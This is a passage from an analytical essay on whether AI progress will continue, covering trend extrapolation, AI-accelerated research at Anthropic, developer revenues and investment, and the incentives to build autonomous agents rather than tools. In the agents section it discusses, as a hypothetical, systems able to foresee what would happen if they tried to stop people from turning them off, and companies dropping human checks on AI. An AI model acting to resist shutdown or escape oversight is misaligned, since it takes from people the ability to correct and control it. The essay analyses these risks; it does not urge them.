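Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, ran a larger test on the cost histories of 53 other technologies, from transistors to beer. At various past dates, they fitted a trend to the five most recent yearly changes and extended it by up to 20 years, which gave them 6,391 forecasts to check. The method uses no information about who makes the technology or why. Some trends broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless.

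Their model also shows how large an error to expect. If a cost fluctuates around its trend by K a year (measured in logarithms), and a forecaster uses m years of changes to predict τ years ahead, the typical error is

K × √(τ + τ²/m)

The first term under the root comes from shocks that accumulate, and the second from error in estimating the trend. Transistor costs fell by about 39% a year, with K at 0.24. If we used five years of changes to forecast the cost five years ahead, we would expect it to fall by a factor of 12, and the forecast would typically be wrong by a factor of about 2 in either direction. That is accurate enough to show that transistors will become much cheaper, but not to predict the year in which they will reach a given price.

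Two features of the study make it less reassuring about AI. Technologies that improved faster also had noisier trends, and the time horizon has grown faster than any of these costs fell. Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies because their improvement over the whole period wasn't statistically significant, which a forecaster in 1970 could not have known. Nuclear power, which became more expensive, was one of the 13.

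Another question is whether effort or the passage of time drives such trends. Under Wright's law, a technology's cost depends on the number of units produced so far, while under the generalised form of Moore's law it depends on the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two and found that forecasts based on production were only slightly better. In the vast majority of cases, both forecasts missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

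When production grows at a steady rate, each doubling takes the same time, so the two laws give nearly the same forecast. Their forecasts differ when production stalls. A long run of good forecasts made while people kept producing more therefore isn't evidence that effort hardly matters. It can't show what would happen if they stopped, which is the case premise 2 depends on.

### Moore's law and the Lucas critique

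Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. People who extended the trend without considering chipmakers' motives predicted well for decades. But the industry was also planning around the trend. From the 1990s, chipmakers and their suppliers published shared roadmaps of what each new generation of chips would require and when. A company that expected its rivals to keep to the schedule had a strong reason to keep to it too.

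Keeping up with Moore's law took more and more work. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of chips had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The trend held because the industry kept increasing its effort. The pace slowed in the 2010s as each generation of chips became harder and more expensive to make.

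So Moore's law supports both sides, because it shows that a trend can include a motive and remain a good guide for a very long time, but also that the trend was never independent of the motive. According to Fisher and Severini, the inventor Ray Kurzweil used Moore's law as a template for technology in general. He accepted that any single technology levels off, but argued that a successor then takes over, so overall progress stays exponential. This answers the objection that a particular kind of chip has physical limits, but somebody still has to pay for the successor.

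The economist Robert Lucas gave a more general reason for caution in 1976. He argued that a statistical regularity is a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because it depends on how people behave, which changes when the policy changes. The standard example is that unemployment used to be low when inflation was high. If a government raised inflation to create jobs, workers and companies would come to expect it, and the extra jobs would disappear.

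METR's trend may be open to the same objection, since governments, investors and developers now read the chart and can act on it. In early November 2026, METR published its finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei postponed the initial training of the company's latest model by at least six weeks. He said no specific incident prompted the delay, and he had already called for a slowdown in September, so METR's finding may not have caused it. But anyone who extrapolated Anthropic's trend at the start of November assumed, probably without thinking about it, that this training would start on time.

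The delay itself is small, at about a third of a 131-day doubling, and a single postponement doesn't change the slope of the line.

People may equally respond to a trend by speeding up. Fisher and Severini argue that the belief that AI will transform society creates pressure to get there first. If so, the forecast helps bring about what it predicts, as it did with Moore's law. The Lucas critique is therefore a reason to put less weight on a trend's good past fit once many people have begun to act on the trend, but not a reason to expect slower progress. Even the reason to discount past fit is weaker than it was, because horizons have kept growing since METR published its trend in March 2025.

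### Ceilings and double counting

Some limits don't depend on anyone's behaviour. A computing budget of $10 billion that multiplied by 3.6 each year would reach about $6 trillion in five years, roughly a twentieth of world economic output. However much a company wants powerful AI, it can't spend money that neither it nor its investors have. Building also takes time. Whitfill and colleagues cite work by Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who argued in 2025 that growth in compute will slow because of increasing lead times.

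The historian Henry Adams made a forecast of this kind more than a century ago. As Fisher and Severini recount, he derived a "Law of Acceleration" from how quickly coal extraction doubled, extended it to human thought, and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Coal extraction depended on what mines could yield and what customers would buy, but Adams based his law only on the growth rate and included neither.

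More capable models can raise the financial ceiling by bringing in revenue, though only for a while, because customers' budgets are limited too. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls this a flywheel, because more revenue pays for more compute. By his figures, the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, has grown faster each year since 2024. As long as that continues, the budget can grow without investors becoming more patient.

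Double counting also tends to happen with revenue and profit, because the trend already reflects what companies expect to earn. Suppose a forecaster gives the trend an 80% chance of lasting three more years because similar trends usually do, then raises the figure to 95% because companies expect enormous profits. The increase counts those expectations twice. It is like predicting a runner's next lap from her last ten and then taking off a second for her determination, which already affected those ten times.

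Evidence about motives adds information to a trend when it concerns a change. If the runner has just learned that there is a prize, or has hurt her knee, a forecast based only on her last ten laps leaves out something relevant. Similarly, a forecaster can learn something from contracts for chips that haven't been delivered, or from signs that revenue is growing faster than costs, because these bear on whether incentives will keep up with the spending required. Knowing that companies want powerful AI very much doesn't add information in this way, because it isn't a change.

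The two-step form avoids this mistake if trends support only feasibility and incentives support only the claim that people will try. But a forecaster who gives each step 80% and multiplies them to get 64% makes a different mistake, because this treats the steps as independent. Budgets affect both steps, so powerful AI is more likely to become feasible in futures where investors stay keen. The right figure would therefore be higher than 64%, and the forecaster should estimate it using the probability of the second step given that the first has come true.

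### Whether AI can supply the effort itself

So far, people have done nearly all AI research. If AI takes over more of it, progress may depend less on human effort, and so less on human motives. METR wrote in its 2025 paper that substantial automation of AI research was likely once time horizons reached tens of hours, which is about where the newest models are now.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far, despite the redactions. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the doubling of Anthropic's pace. It tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, with other causes more important in late 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and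 drops to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included.

In Whitfill and colleagues' model, horizons grow in proportion to compute. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, the model seems too strict. It could still hold if compute for experiments grew faster instead, since METR's statement covers only training. Otherwise, the 626-day doubling time is too long for a company with capable AI assistants.

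METR's headline figure measures how much faster progress has become, whatever the cause. Working out how much of the increase is due to AI requires comparing the company's progress with what it would have achieved without the extra help. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the other causes alone would have brought it to 1.2 times its old level. AI then raised it from 1.2 to 2, so a company could truthfully report that its pace had doubled when AI had multiplied it by only about 1.7.

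Anthropic's own estimate in September, in the document released with Claude Opus 5.5, was a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, as Zvi notes. That is less than a doubling, but because it is a minimum and METR's figure also includes newer, unreleased models, the two estimates are closer than they look. The disagreement isn't only about the size of the speed-up, though. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

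Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure in informal polls. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that those using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Infobae reports that METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, partly because one person's productivity gain can differ from the company's. Even if the answers were accurate, they could be consistent with a doubling. If half of a project consists of waiting for experiments to finish, doing the other half 12 times as fast makes the whole project only about 1.8 times as fast.

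That waiting is why compute still matters. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues treat algorithmic progress as depending on researchers as well as experiments, using estimates for OpenAI, whose staff has been growing 1.6-fold a year. On these estimates, freezing spending in the example above cuts progress to 31% of its old speed, or a doubling about every 426 days. To get back to 131 days with spending still frozen, research labour would have to grow about 22-fold a year, which is faster than any company can hire.

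AI labour could grow that fast, but it runs on chips, and a frozen budget buys only 1.4 times as much computation each year. The rest of the growth, a factor of about 16, would have to come from models that do better research or need less computation to run. Some researchers think this could happen through a "software-only singularity", in which better algorithms produce AI systems that are better at research, and these find still better algorithms without more hardware. The paper's main model rules this out by assuming that more labour of any kind does not speed up algorithmic progress.

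For now, people still do the research. Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds it up mainly as an assistant. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and wasn't confident.

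If AI does take over the research, people will have to do less for premise 2 to hold. Someone would still have to be willing to keep funding the work, but the budget would no longer have to more than triple every year to maintain the old rate of progress. Slowing down would also become more deliberate. A company can now slow down by not raising its spending, but a company whose researchers are AIs would have to decide to switch some of them off.

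## How strong the commercial incentive is

Companies and their investors have supplied nearly all the money for AI so far, and they will keep investing more only while they expect to profit. Each increase in spending has to bring in enough revenue, or raise expectations of future revenue enough, to fund the next.

### What AI could be worth, and to whom

Labour is the largest cost in the economy. In an early 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the world's wages at more than $50 trillion a year. If AI could do a fifth of that work at negligible cost, the world would save $10 trillion a year. Amodei told Patel he found it hard to see how AI revenue could fail to reach trillions of dollars before 2030.

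Employers' savings aren't the same as AI developers' revenue, though. An employer pays a bookkeeper $60,000 because bookkeepers are scarce. If several companies sold software that did the same job, they would undercut each other until it cost far less, and most of the saving would go to the employer or the employer's customers. In a similar example from Amodei, AI that cured diseases would create enormous value, but much of it would go to patients, and drug companies and AI companies would divide the rest. A developer's incentive depends on its own gain, so we can infer little from the $10 trillion until we know what share the developer can keep.

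William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that past innovators captured about 2.2% of the value of their innovations as profit beyond a normal return. The same share of a $10 trillion annual saving would be $220 billion a year. At twenty times annual profit, the innovators would be worth $4.4 trillion, about three times investors' valuation of Anthropic in November 2026. Chipmakers would take some of that profit, but even a small share of the saving would be a strong incentive, provided that AI can do a fifth of the world's paid work.

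How much developers keep depends largely on how many of them there are. Amodei expects three or four, as in cloud computing, because entering the business costs so much. He cites a standard model named after the economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, in which each company decides how much to sell while taking its rivals' sales as given. If the companies are identical and demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the profit on each sale is

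price − c = (a − c) / (n + 1)

Here c is the cost of serving one more customer, a is the highest price any customer would pay, and n is the number of companies. Three companies would each charge c plus a quarter of the gap between a and c, and their combined profit would be three quarters of a monopolist's. With thirty companies, it would be about an eighth.

This doesn't yet count the cost of training the models or the effect of imitation. Patel objected that a developer's margin depends on how good the alternative is, so a company that stopped training new models might be profitable for two months before rivals overtook it. In the formula, a cheap model that is nearly as good lowers the value of a, because customers won't pay much more than its price for the better model. Patel added that few technologies spread as fast as improvements in AI algorithms. Amodei replied that AI models differ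 from one another more than cloud services do, which should protect margins.

Imitation makes an existing model less valuable, but it also gives its developer a reason to train the next one. Whether the next model is profitable depends on how long its lead lasts. A model that costs $10 billion to train and earns $2 billion a month after running costs needs a five-month lead to break even. If its successor costs $30 billion and earns the same amount per month, it needs a fifteen-month lead.

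### What the developers earn

The best figures come from Anthropic, because it had to publish a prospectus in October before selling shares to the public. OpenAI is still private, and most of its figures come from unnamed people or from documents it showed to investors.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue, end of September 2026 | $71 billion | about $50 billion |
| Latest annualised revenue | $81 billion (31 October) | about $50 billion (end of November) |
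| Revenue, third quarter | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion or $13.5 billion |
| Computing commitments | up to $807 billion over about ten years | about $750 billion by the end of the decade |

Rai's *Anthropic IPO* gives Anthropic's revenue and loss, based on the prospectus. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) gives the lower figure for OpenAI's loss, and Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026) gives the higher one, which comes from the Financial Times.

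Annualised revenue, or run rate, projects revenue from a recent month or so over a full year. It is much higher than the past twelve months' revenue when a company is growing fast. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had reached $9–10 billion in 2025, but according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), the company took in $4.59 billion that year.

The two companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes sales that cloud companies make on its behalf, and OpenAI doesn't. In late September, news outlets reported that OpenAI's run rate was about $70 billion. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue US$20 billion less than previously signalled* explains that the figure came from OpenAI's investors, who had tried to make it comparable with Anthropic's. If the adjustment was sound, OpenAI's run rate in September was about the same as Anthropic's, which was $71 billion.

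Since then they have diverged. Anthropic added $10 billion in October alone. OpenAI's run rate didn't grow in October or November, which left it nearly 20% below the company's own outlook, according to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in Hindustan Times, *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The Journal's sources mainly blamed the weak reception of GPT-6.2. Reuters couldn't immediately verify the report, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*. If the report is right, one disappointing model was enough to stop a $50 billion business from growing for two months.

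Amodei explained with round numbers why such companies lose money. In his example, a model costs $1 billion to train, brings in $4 billion, and costs $1 billion to run, for a profit of $2 billion. Meanwhile the company is spending $10 billion on the next model, so it loses money even though each model is profitable. On this account the losses would end if training budgets stopped growing so fast, but premise 2 is that the rate will hold.

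Anthropic has nonetheless come close to paying its own way. Computing cost it 201% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). It made its first operating profit, of nearly $1 billion, in the second quarter. (Its reported net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year looks alarming, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge that arose because the company had become more valuable.)

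OpenAI is much further from this point. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports a forecast that the company will burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, even if its revenue triples to $105 billion that year.

The commitments show how much growth both companies are counting on. Anthropic's commitments average about $81 billion a year, as much as its current run rate. OpenAI's average nearly $190 billion a year over four years, almost four times its run rate. Some of Anthropic's agreements are conditional, so it may pay less, but Daily Sabah reports that it must pay for many of them whether or not it uses the capacity.

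### What the equipment has to earn

Most of the equipment belongs to larger companies. After their first-quarter results, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). By July their plans totaled $720–745 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the October total at $720–740 billion. Microsoft had cut its figure by $5 billion because of late deliveries rather than weaker demand.

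If the companies write off one year's equipment purchases of $725 billion over five years, the equipment has to bring in $145 billion a year in gross profit, before power and staff costs, to return the money. An investor who also wants a 10% annual return needs about $191 billion a year. If the companies spent the same amount every year, by the fifth year they would be writing off five years' purchases, or $725 billion annually.

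The comparison doesn't account for the equipment's use in search, advertising and ordinary web hosting, or for buildings lasting much longer than five years, though the best chips may become outdated sooner. Cloud computing revenue gives a rough idea of how much the equipment earns. According to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*, Google's cloud revenue grew by 103% in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, and revenue from Microsoft's Azure grew by 48% to $33.2 billion. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports 39% growth, to $46 billion, for Amazon's cloud business. Together the three took in about $39 billion more than in the same quarter of 2025, or $157 billion more at an annual rate.

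That figure is revenue rather than gross profit, and some of it comes from AI developers spending their investors' money. But it is the right order of magnitude, and most of it came from equipment bought before this year's. A company could reasonably keep buying equipment at the present rate without believing that powerful AI will be built.

The companies seem unlikely to keep increasing their purchases as fast as they have. The Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026) compares the four companies' capital spending with the cash their businesses generate. In the first nine months of 2025, they had $144 billion left over. A year later, spending had risen by 93% and cash by only 24%, leaving $1.3 billion for the same nine months. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had stopped buying back their own shares.

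If large data-centre companies' spending grows faster than their cash, they will have to draw on savings, borrow or sell new shares. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) attributes to Bank of America an estimate that these companies will spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their businesses bring in. Even that would be growth of less than 60%. Frontier developers' budgets can grow faster than total capital spending only by taking a larger share of it, which they can't keep doing once that share reaches 100%.

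### Whether the customers profit

Customers eventually have to pay for all this, and many can't yet show a profit from it. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

The figure counts companies, not dollars, so it could stay flat while the companies that do benefit gain more and more. A company could also save money with AI, pass the savings on to customers because its rivals had done the same, and truthfully report no extra profit, but still have to pay for AI. So flat profits are weaker evidence against future demand for AI than they seem.

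Software is a more worrying case, because Anthropic earns much of its revenue there. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Writing code faster doesn't help much if people still take as long to review it, test it and decide what is worth building. AI developers mostly charge by how much text or code a model processes, so their revenue rises with coding activity. A customer who looked at releases and downloads might well decide to buy less.

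Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year before, The Indian Express reports. This shows that they expect AI to be worth the money. They may be wrong, and because they pay by usage, they could cut back within weeks.

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) is the best-known low estimate of AI's economy-wide gains. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that companies would profitably hand to AI within ten years, about 4.6%, by the average cost saving on those tasks, about 14%, and got a total productivity increase of about 0.66% over the decade.

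If this estimate is right, most of the money now going into AI is wasted. But it depends almost entirely on the share of tasks that AI could profitably do. If that share were 46%, the same method would give a gain ten times as large. Acemoglu took his inputs from studies of much weaker models, so his result measures the value of those models rather than that of powerful AI. Using it to argue that powerful AI won't be profitable assumes that AI will never get far beyond those models.

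In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products and getting those products adopted. They argue that adoption happens only as fast as people and organisations change. Factories took roughly forty years to get the full benefit of electricity, because they first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their work. On this view, even very capable AI might take decades to bring in the revenue its developers need.

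Amodei accepts that adoption takes time because large companies have to consult lawyers, change security permissions and rewrite old software. He expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, though "not infinitely fast". Patel suspects that people blame slow adoption when a model isn't good enough. He points out that companies hire people all the time, which is harder than adopting a capable AI should be. An AI could read a company's files in minutes, and a company that had found a good one could copy it.

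The two explanations have different consequences for premise 2. If Patel is right, disappointing profits are a sign that the AI isn't yet powerful, and money will come in quickly once it is. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, developers could build something very capable and still run out of money while waiting for customers to reorganise. Anthropic's rapid growth shows that companies can start buying AI quickly, but it doesn't show that they can reorganise quickly enough to profit from it.

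### Why a developer that expects rapid progress limits its purchases

Patel asked Amodei why, if he expected "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years, he didn't buy as much computing power as he could. Amodei answered that he was much surer of the technology than of when the revenue would follow. It might take one or two years, or possibly as many as five. A company has to order data centres a year or two before it needs them, so it must guess its future revenue.

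At the start of 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion, after growing roughly tenfold each year. Two more years of that growth would bring it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and the company could have ordered $1 trillion a year of computing in anticipation. But Amodei said that if revenue then reached only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. He therefore bought enough computing to cover strong growth but not the full tenfold, and accepted that Anthropic might have to turn some customers away.

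Events so far support both his optimism and his caution. If Anthropic adds another $10 billion in each of November and December, it will finish 2026 at about $101 billion, another tenfold increase in a year. But if it then keeps adding $10 billion a month, it will finish 2027 at about $220 billion. That would be an extraordinary success, but a company that owed $1 trillion a year for computing would still go bankrupt.

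Patel objected that he would happily spend $5 trillion on a real country of geniuses. If customers were slow to hire the geniuses, he said, the geniuses could start their own companies or work on better AI. Amodei replied that returns to research spending are roughly logarithmic, so each extra dollar buys less progress than the one before. A developer that already spends $50 billion a year on research may gain more by spending the next $20 billion on serving customers.

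A developer therefore risks more by ordering too much than too little, since an order that is too large can put it out of business, while one that is too small only loses it some profit. Even a developer that is confident about powerful AI will base its spending on the revenue it can foresee and the money investors will provide. This makes a sudden collapse less likely, but confidence in the technology can't sustain the growth in spending if revenue lags.

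### What would make investors stop

A defender of premise 2 can reply that investors pay for expected returns, so weak profits today don't mean the investors are wrong. The clearest evidence that they still expect high returns is Anthropic's share offering in November. It raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous share offering, and Rai cites a report that investors asked for nearly seven times as many shares as were available. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) reports that about $79 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. The offering price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion.

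PitchBook (2026), which sells investment data, calculated that an earlier valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030, with 40–50% of it left after the direct costs of serving customers. If the required revenue rises in proportion to the valuation, a valuation of $1.5 trillion would require about $540–700 billion. Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by about 60–70% a year for four years, which is far slower than it has been growing. The revenue would then equal little more than 1% of the world's wages, so investors can find the price acceptable without believing that AI will be able to do everyone's job.

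Seven technology companies bought a further $26 billion of shares, including Google and Nvidia, which supply computing power or chips to AI developers. Part of what a supplier invests in a customer comes back to it as orders. Such an investment can be sensible, but it is weaker evidence of what AI is worth than a purchase by an investor with nothing to sell to AI developers.

Two weeks before the offering, AI shares fell sharply. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost 5.5% in its worst day since April 2025, and Nvidia lost almost $450 billion in market value, as IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Stock Tumbles Alongside Qualcomm* (2026) reports. Investors were worried about interest rates, debt and restrictions on building data centres. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, links the fall to midterm votes in favour of such restrictions. The largest share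 offering in history still went ahead, at more than the price first proposed.

Anthropic's shares dipped below the offer price, then recovered, rising even on the day the company announced a delay in training. OpenAI shrank its latest funding round and lowered the valuation it was asking for to $1.25 trillion. Investors seem to have become choosier about which developers they fund, but they are still investing.

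They would have better reasons to stop if revenue stalled for a year instead of two months, since the computing bills would still be due. Cheap imitations could also give them reason to stop by lowering prices. PitchBook estimated that if Anthropic kept less than 35% of its revenue after direct costs, its fair value would fall by 70–81%. Higher interest rates also matter more than they did a year ago, because capital spending now uses nearly all the cash the largest companies generate.

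Even then, work wouldn't stop at once. OpenAI said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, enough for about three years at the rate it expects to use up cash in 2027. A developer's bankruptcy also doesn't destroy its chips or what its researchers know. When telecommunications companies collapsed after 2000, their fibre-optic cables stayed in the ground, and later internet companies used them cheaply. Chips become outdated much faster than cable, so a long slump would leave less usable equipment behind. But it would barely weaken a forecast that gives no date, because the same $50 trillion in wages would still be there when investors came back.

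## Whether the incentive is for agents or for limited tools

AI can be worth a lot of money without making any decisions of its own. Route-planning software finds better routes across a city than most drivers could, but leaves the driving to them. People in this debate call such a system a tool, and use "agent" for a system that chooses and carries out a series of steps towards a goal. If customers are content with tools, developers can profit without building agents.

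Powerful AI, as defined here, doesn't have to be an agent. A system that answered scientific questions better than any scientist would be powerful even if it did nothing else. So a preference for tools would count against the forecast only if it also kept the tools' abilities low. That preference would count much more heavily against arguments that AI threatens humanity, because most of those are about systems that pursue goals.

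### Why useful AI might have to plan

Carlsmith asks whether people will have incentives to build systems with two properties besides capability. One is agentic planning, which means making and carrying out plans using a model of the world, so writing a business plan on request doesn't count. The other is strategic awareness, which means having a model of the world good enough to predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if the system had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off.

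He expects such incentives mainly because planning is useful. Running a company or designing an experiment involves choosing actions by their likely results, often in unfamiliar situations that leave little room for trial and error. Even a system that only makes predictions may do better if it plans which data to look at and which lines of reasoning to follow. Giving good advice on business or military strategy also requires understanding who has power and how they use it.

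Planners may also be the cheapest systems to make. Most useful tasks have little training data, so a developer may do better to train one system that understands the world broadly and learns new tasks quickly than to build a separate system for each task. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, so the models are likely to learn about their own situation. Finally, training a system hard enough to predict text could lead it to plan internally, even if its designers didn't intend this and couldn't tell that it had happened.

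Carlsmith's example of flammable tables, which manufacturers make because flammable wood is cheapest, applies to these last two reasons. A company that wants its accounts done has no use for software that understands what being switched off would mean, but it may buy such software if nothing else does the accounts as cheaply. This kind of incentive lasts only as long as the price difference. Manufacturers would lose their incentive to use flammable wood if fire-resistant wood became just as cheap, or if they had to pay for the damage from fires.

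Carlsmith is cautious because he thinks arguments of the form "humans use ability Y for task X, so AI will need Y too" have a poor record. When he wrote in 2021, it was unclear whether the AI systems that played the video game StarCraft and wrote complex code planned at all, though one might have expected both tasks to require high-level planning. Self-driving cars had little broad understanding of what was going on, though one might have expected driving to require it. The newest programming systems do write out plans and revise them, so the expectation that coding requires planning looks better now than it did then.

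He also describes how a company could automate its chief executive's planning with several systems that aren't planners. One proposes plans, another predicts how much each plan would earn, a third predicts whether a panel of people would find it legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the plan into tasks. The combination pursues higher earnings for the company even though no single system does. Since the parts are separate, a person could do one of them, such as judging whether a plan is ethical. That would be a useful check for as long as the company was willing to wait for the person's answer.

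### Why companies might remove the person

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that companies won't wait long for a person to check an AI's work. As the other steps in a process get faster, the slowest step takes up more of the total time, so the faster the AI, the more a company gains by removing the person. Suppose a job takes a person ten hours, nine to do the work and one to check it, and an AI takes over the first nine. If the AI is ten times as fast as a person, the job takes 1.9 hours, and dropping the check would make it about twice as fast. If the AI is a hundred times as fast, the job takes 1.09 hours, and dropping the check would make it about twelve times as fast.

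Branwen's best example is "advanced chess", in which people play with a computer's help. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By about 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponent had made a mistake, sometimes one as simple as clicking on the wrong square.

Branwen also argues that agents learn better than tools, because they can choose what to study and can try things that existing data don't cover. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in human games, but it became superhuman only by playing against itself. Since an agent can always choose to only answer questions, it should never be worse than a tool.

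That may be true of ability, but a buyer also has to consider what an agent might do when it should only have answered. Branwen accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to use them to continue. Financial trading supports this view. In 2012 faulty software cost the trading company Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour, but trading companies didn't go back to approving every order by hand. Aviation is a counterexample. Autopilots do most of the flying, and Branwen doubts that human pilots make flights safer overall, but airlines still put two pilots in every cockpit.

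Another essay, *Tools want to become agents*, points out that a tool could recommend being turned into an agent. If someone asks a planning tool for the best way to reach a goal with the resources they have, those resources include the AI, so the best plan may well be one that the AI carries out. The owner can refuse, but would then have to settle for a worse plan.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, call the choice between tools and agents a false one, as part of a broader argument that people have little control over which technologies arrive. They compare two ways of cleaning rooms. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room. But a factory could build a thousand robots that clean a thousand rooms at once, with no human workers. They think the same is true of virtually every job. (They founded Mechanize, a start-up that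 wants to automate all work, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply.)

The example works well against tools that need one person per room, but less well against a system in which one person at a desk supervises fifty robots. That system saves 98% of the labour and keeps somebody who can stop the robots. Removing the supervisor would save only the other 2%, which is a much smaller incentive. A company would have a stronger reason to do it if the robots often had to wait for the supervisor's decision, as in Branwen's argument about speed.

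### Three proposals for less autonomy

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposes many AI services in place of one agent that can do everything. Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a component, and some services develop new services. People choose among the options the services offer. A battle might require decisions faster than people can make, but he argues that people could still choose the strategy at their own pace.

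Drexler claims that buyers would give up neither efficiency nor generality, because the services together could do anything that an AGI could. They could even include agents with bounded tasks. Buyers would lose only the option of giving a system an open-ended goal, such as making money, and leaving it to pursue that goal on its own. Most companies would probably accept that, since they don't hire people on those terms either. But AGI agents could be built even if only a few buyers refused, and Drexler expects that somebody will build them unless others actively prevent it. His services would make them easier to build.

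He also mentions the criticism that developing many separate systems would be expensive. Developers have moved away from the most specialised version of his proposal because they found it cheaper to train one general model and use it for translation, programming and much else. Customers still mostly give that model bounded tasks, though, so his idea of AI as a set of services has held up better than his idea of separate systems.

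In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) describes AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and wants people to build only systems that lack at least one of these. He is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. He cites AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of such a system. It is superhuman at that task, and its training took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that GPT-4's did.

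Aguirre concedes that cures for diseases would take longer to find without AGI, and calls this "a real cost". Employers could also replace fewer workers outright. He sees that as an advantage, and cites economic modelling in which wages rise while AI takes over parts of jobs but collapse once it replaces whole workers. But employers buy the AI, and an employer that could save an entire salary has little reason to prefer a tool that saves a third of one.

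He therefore proposes changing the incentive by law. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would be liable for any harm the systems did, whether or not anyone had been careless. Developers of weak, narrow or passive systems could be exempt. Governments would also cap the computation used to train and run AI.

Suppose an agent would earn its developer $50 million a year more than a tool would, but has a 1% chance each year of doing $10 billion of damage to other people. At present most of that damage wouldn't affect the developer's incentive, because others would bear it. If the developer had to pay for all of it, its expected loss would be $100 million a year, and it would do better to sell the tool. But a company with $2 billion to lose can't pay more than that, so its expected loss is at most $20 million a year, and it would still build the agent. Aguirre would make executives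 personally liable too, and thinks large risks ultimately require regulation.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would aim to understand the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. People could use the system to speed up research, to help build smarter AI more safely, or to check what agents propose to do.

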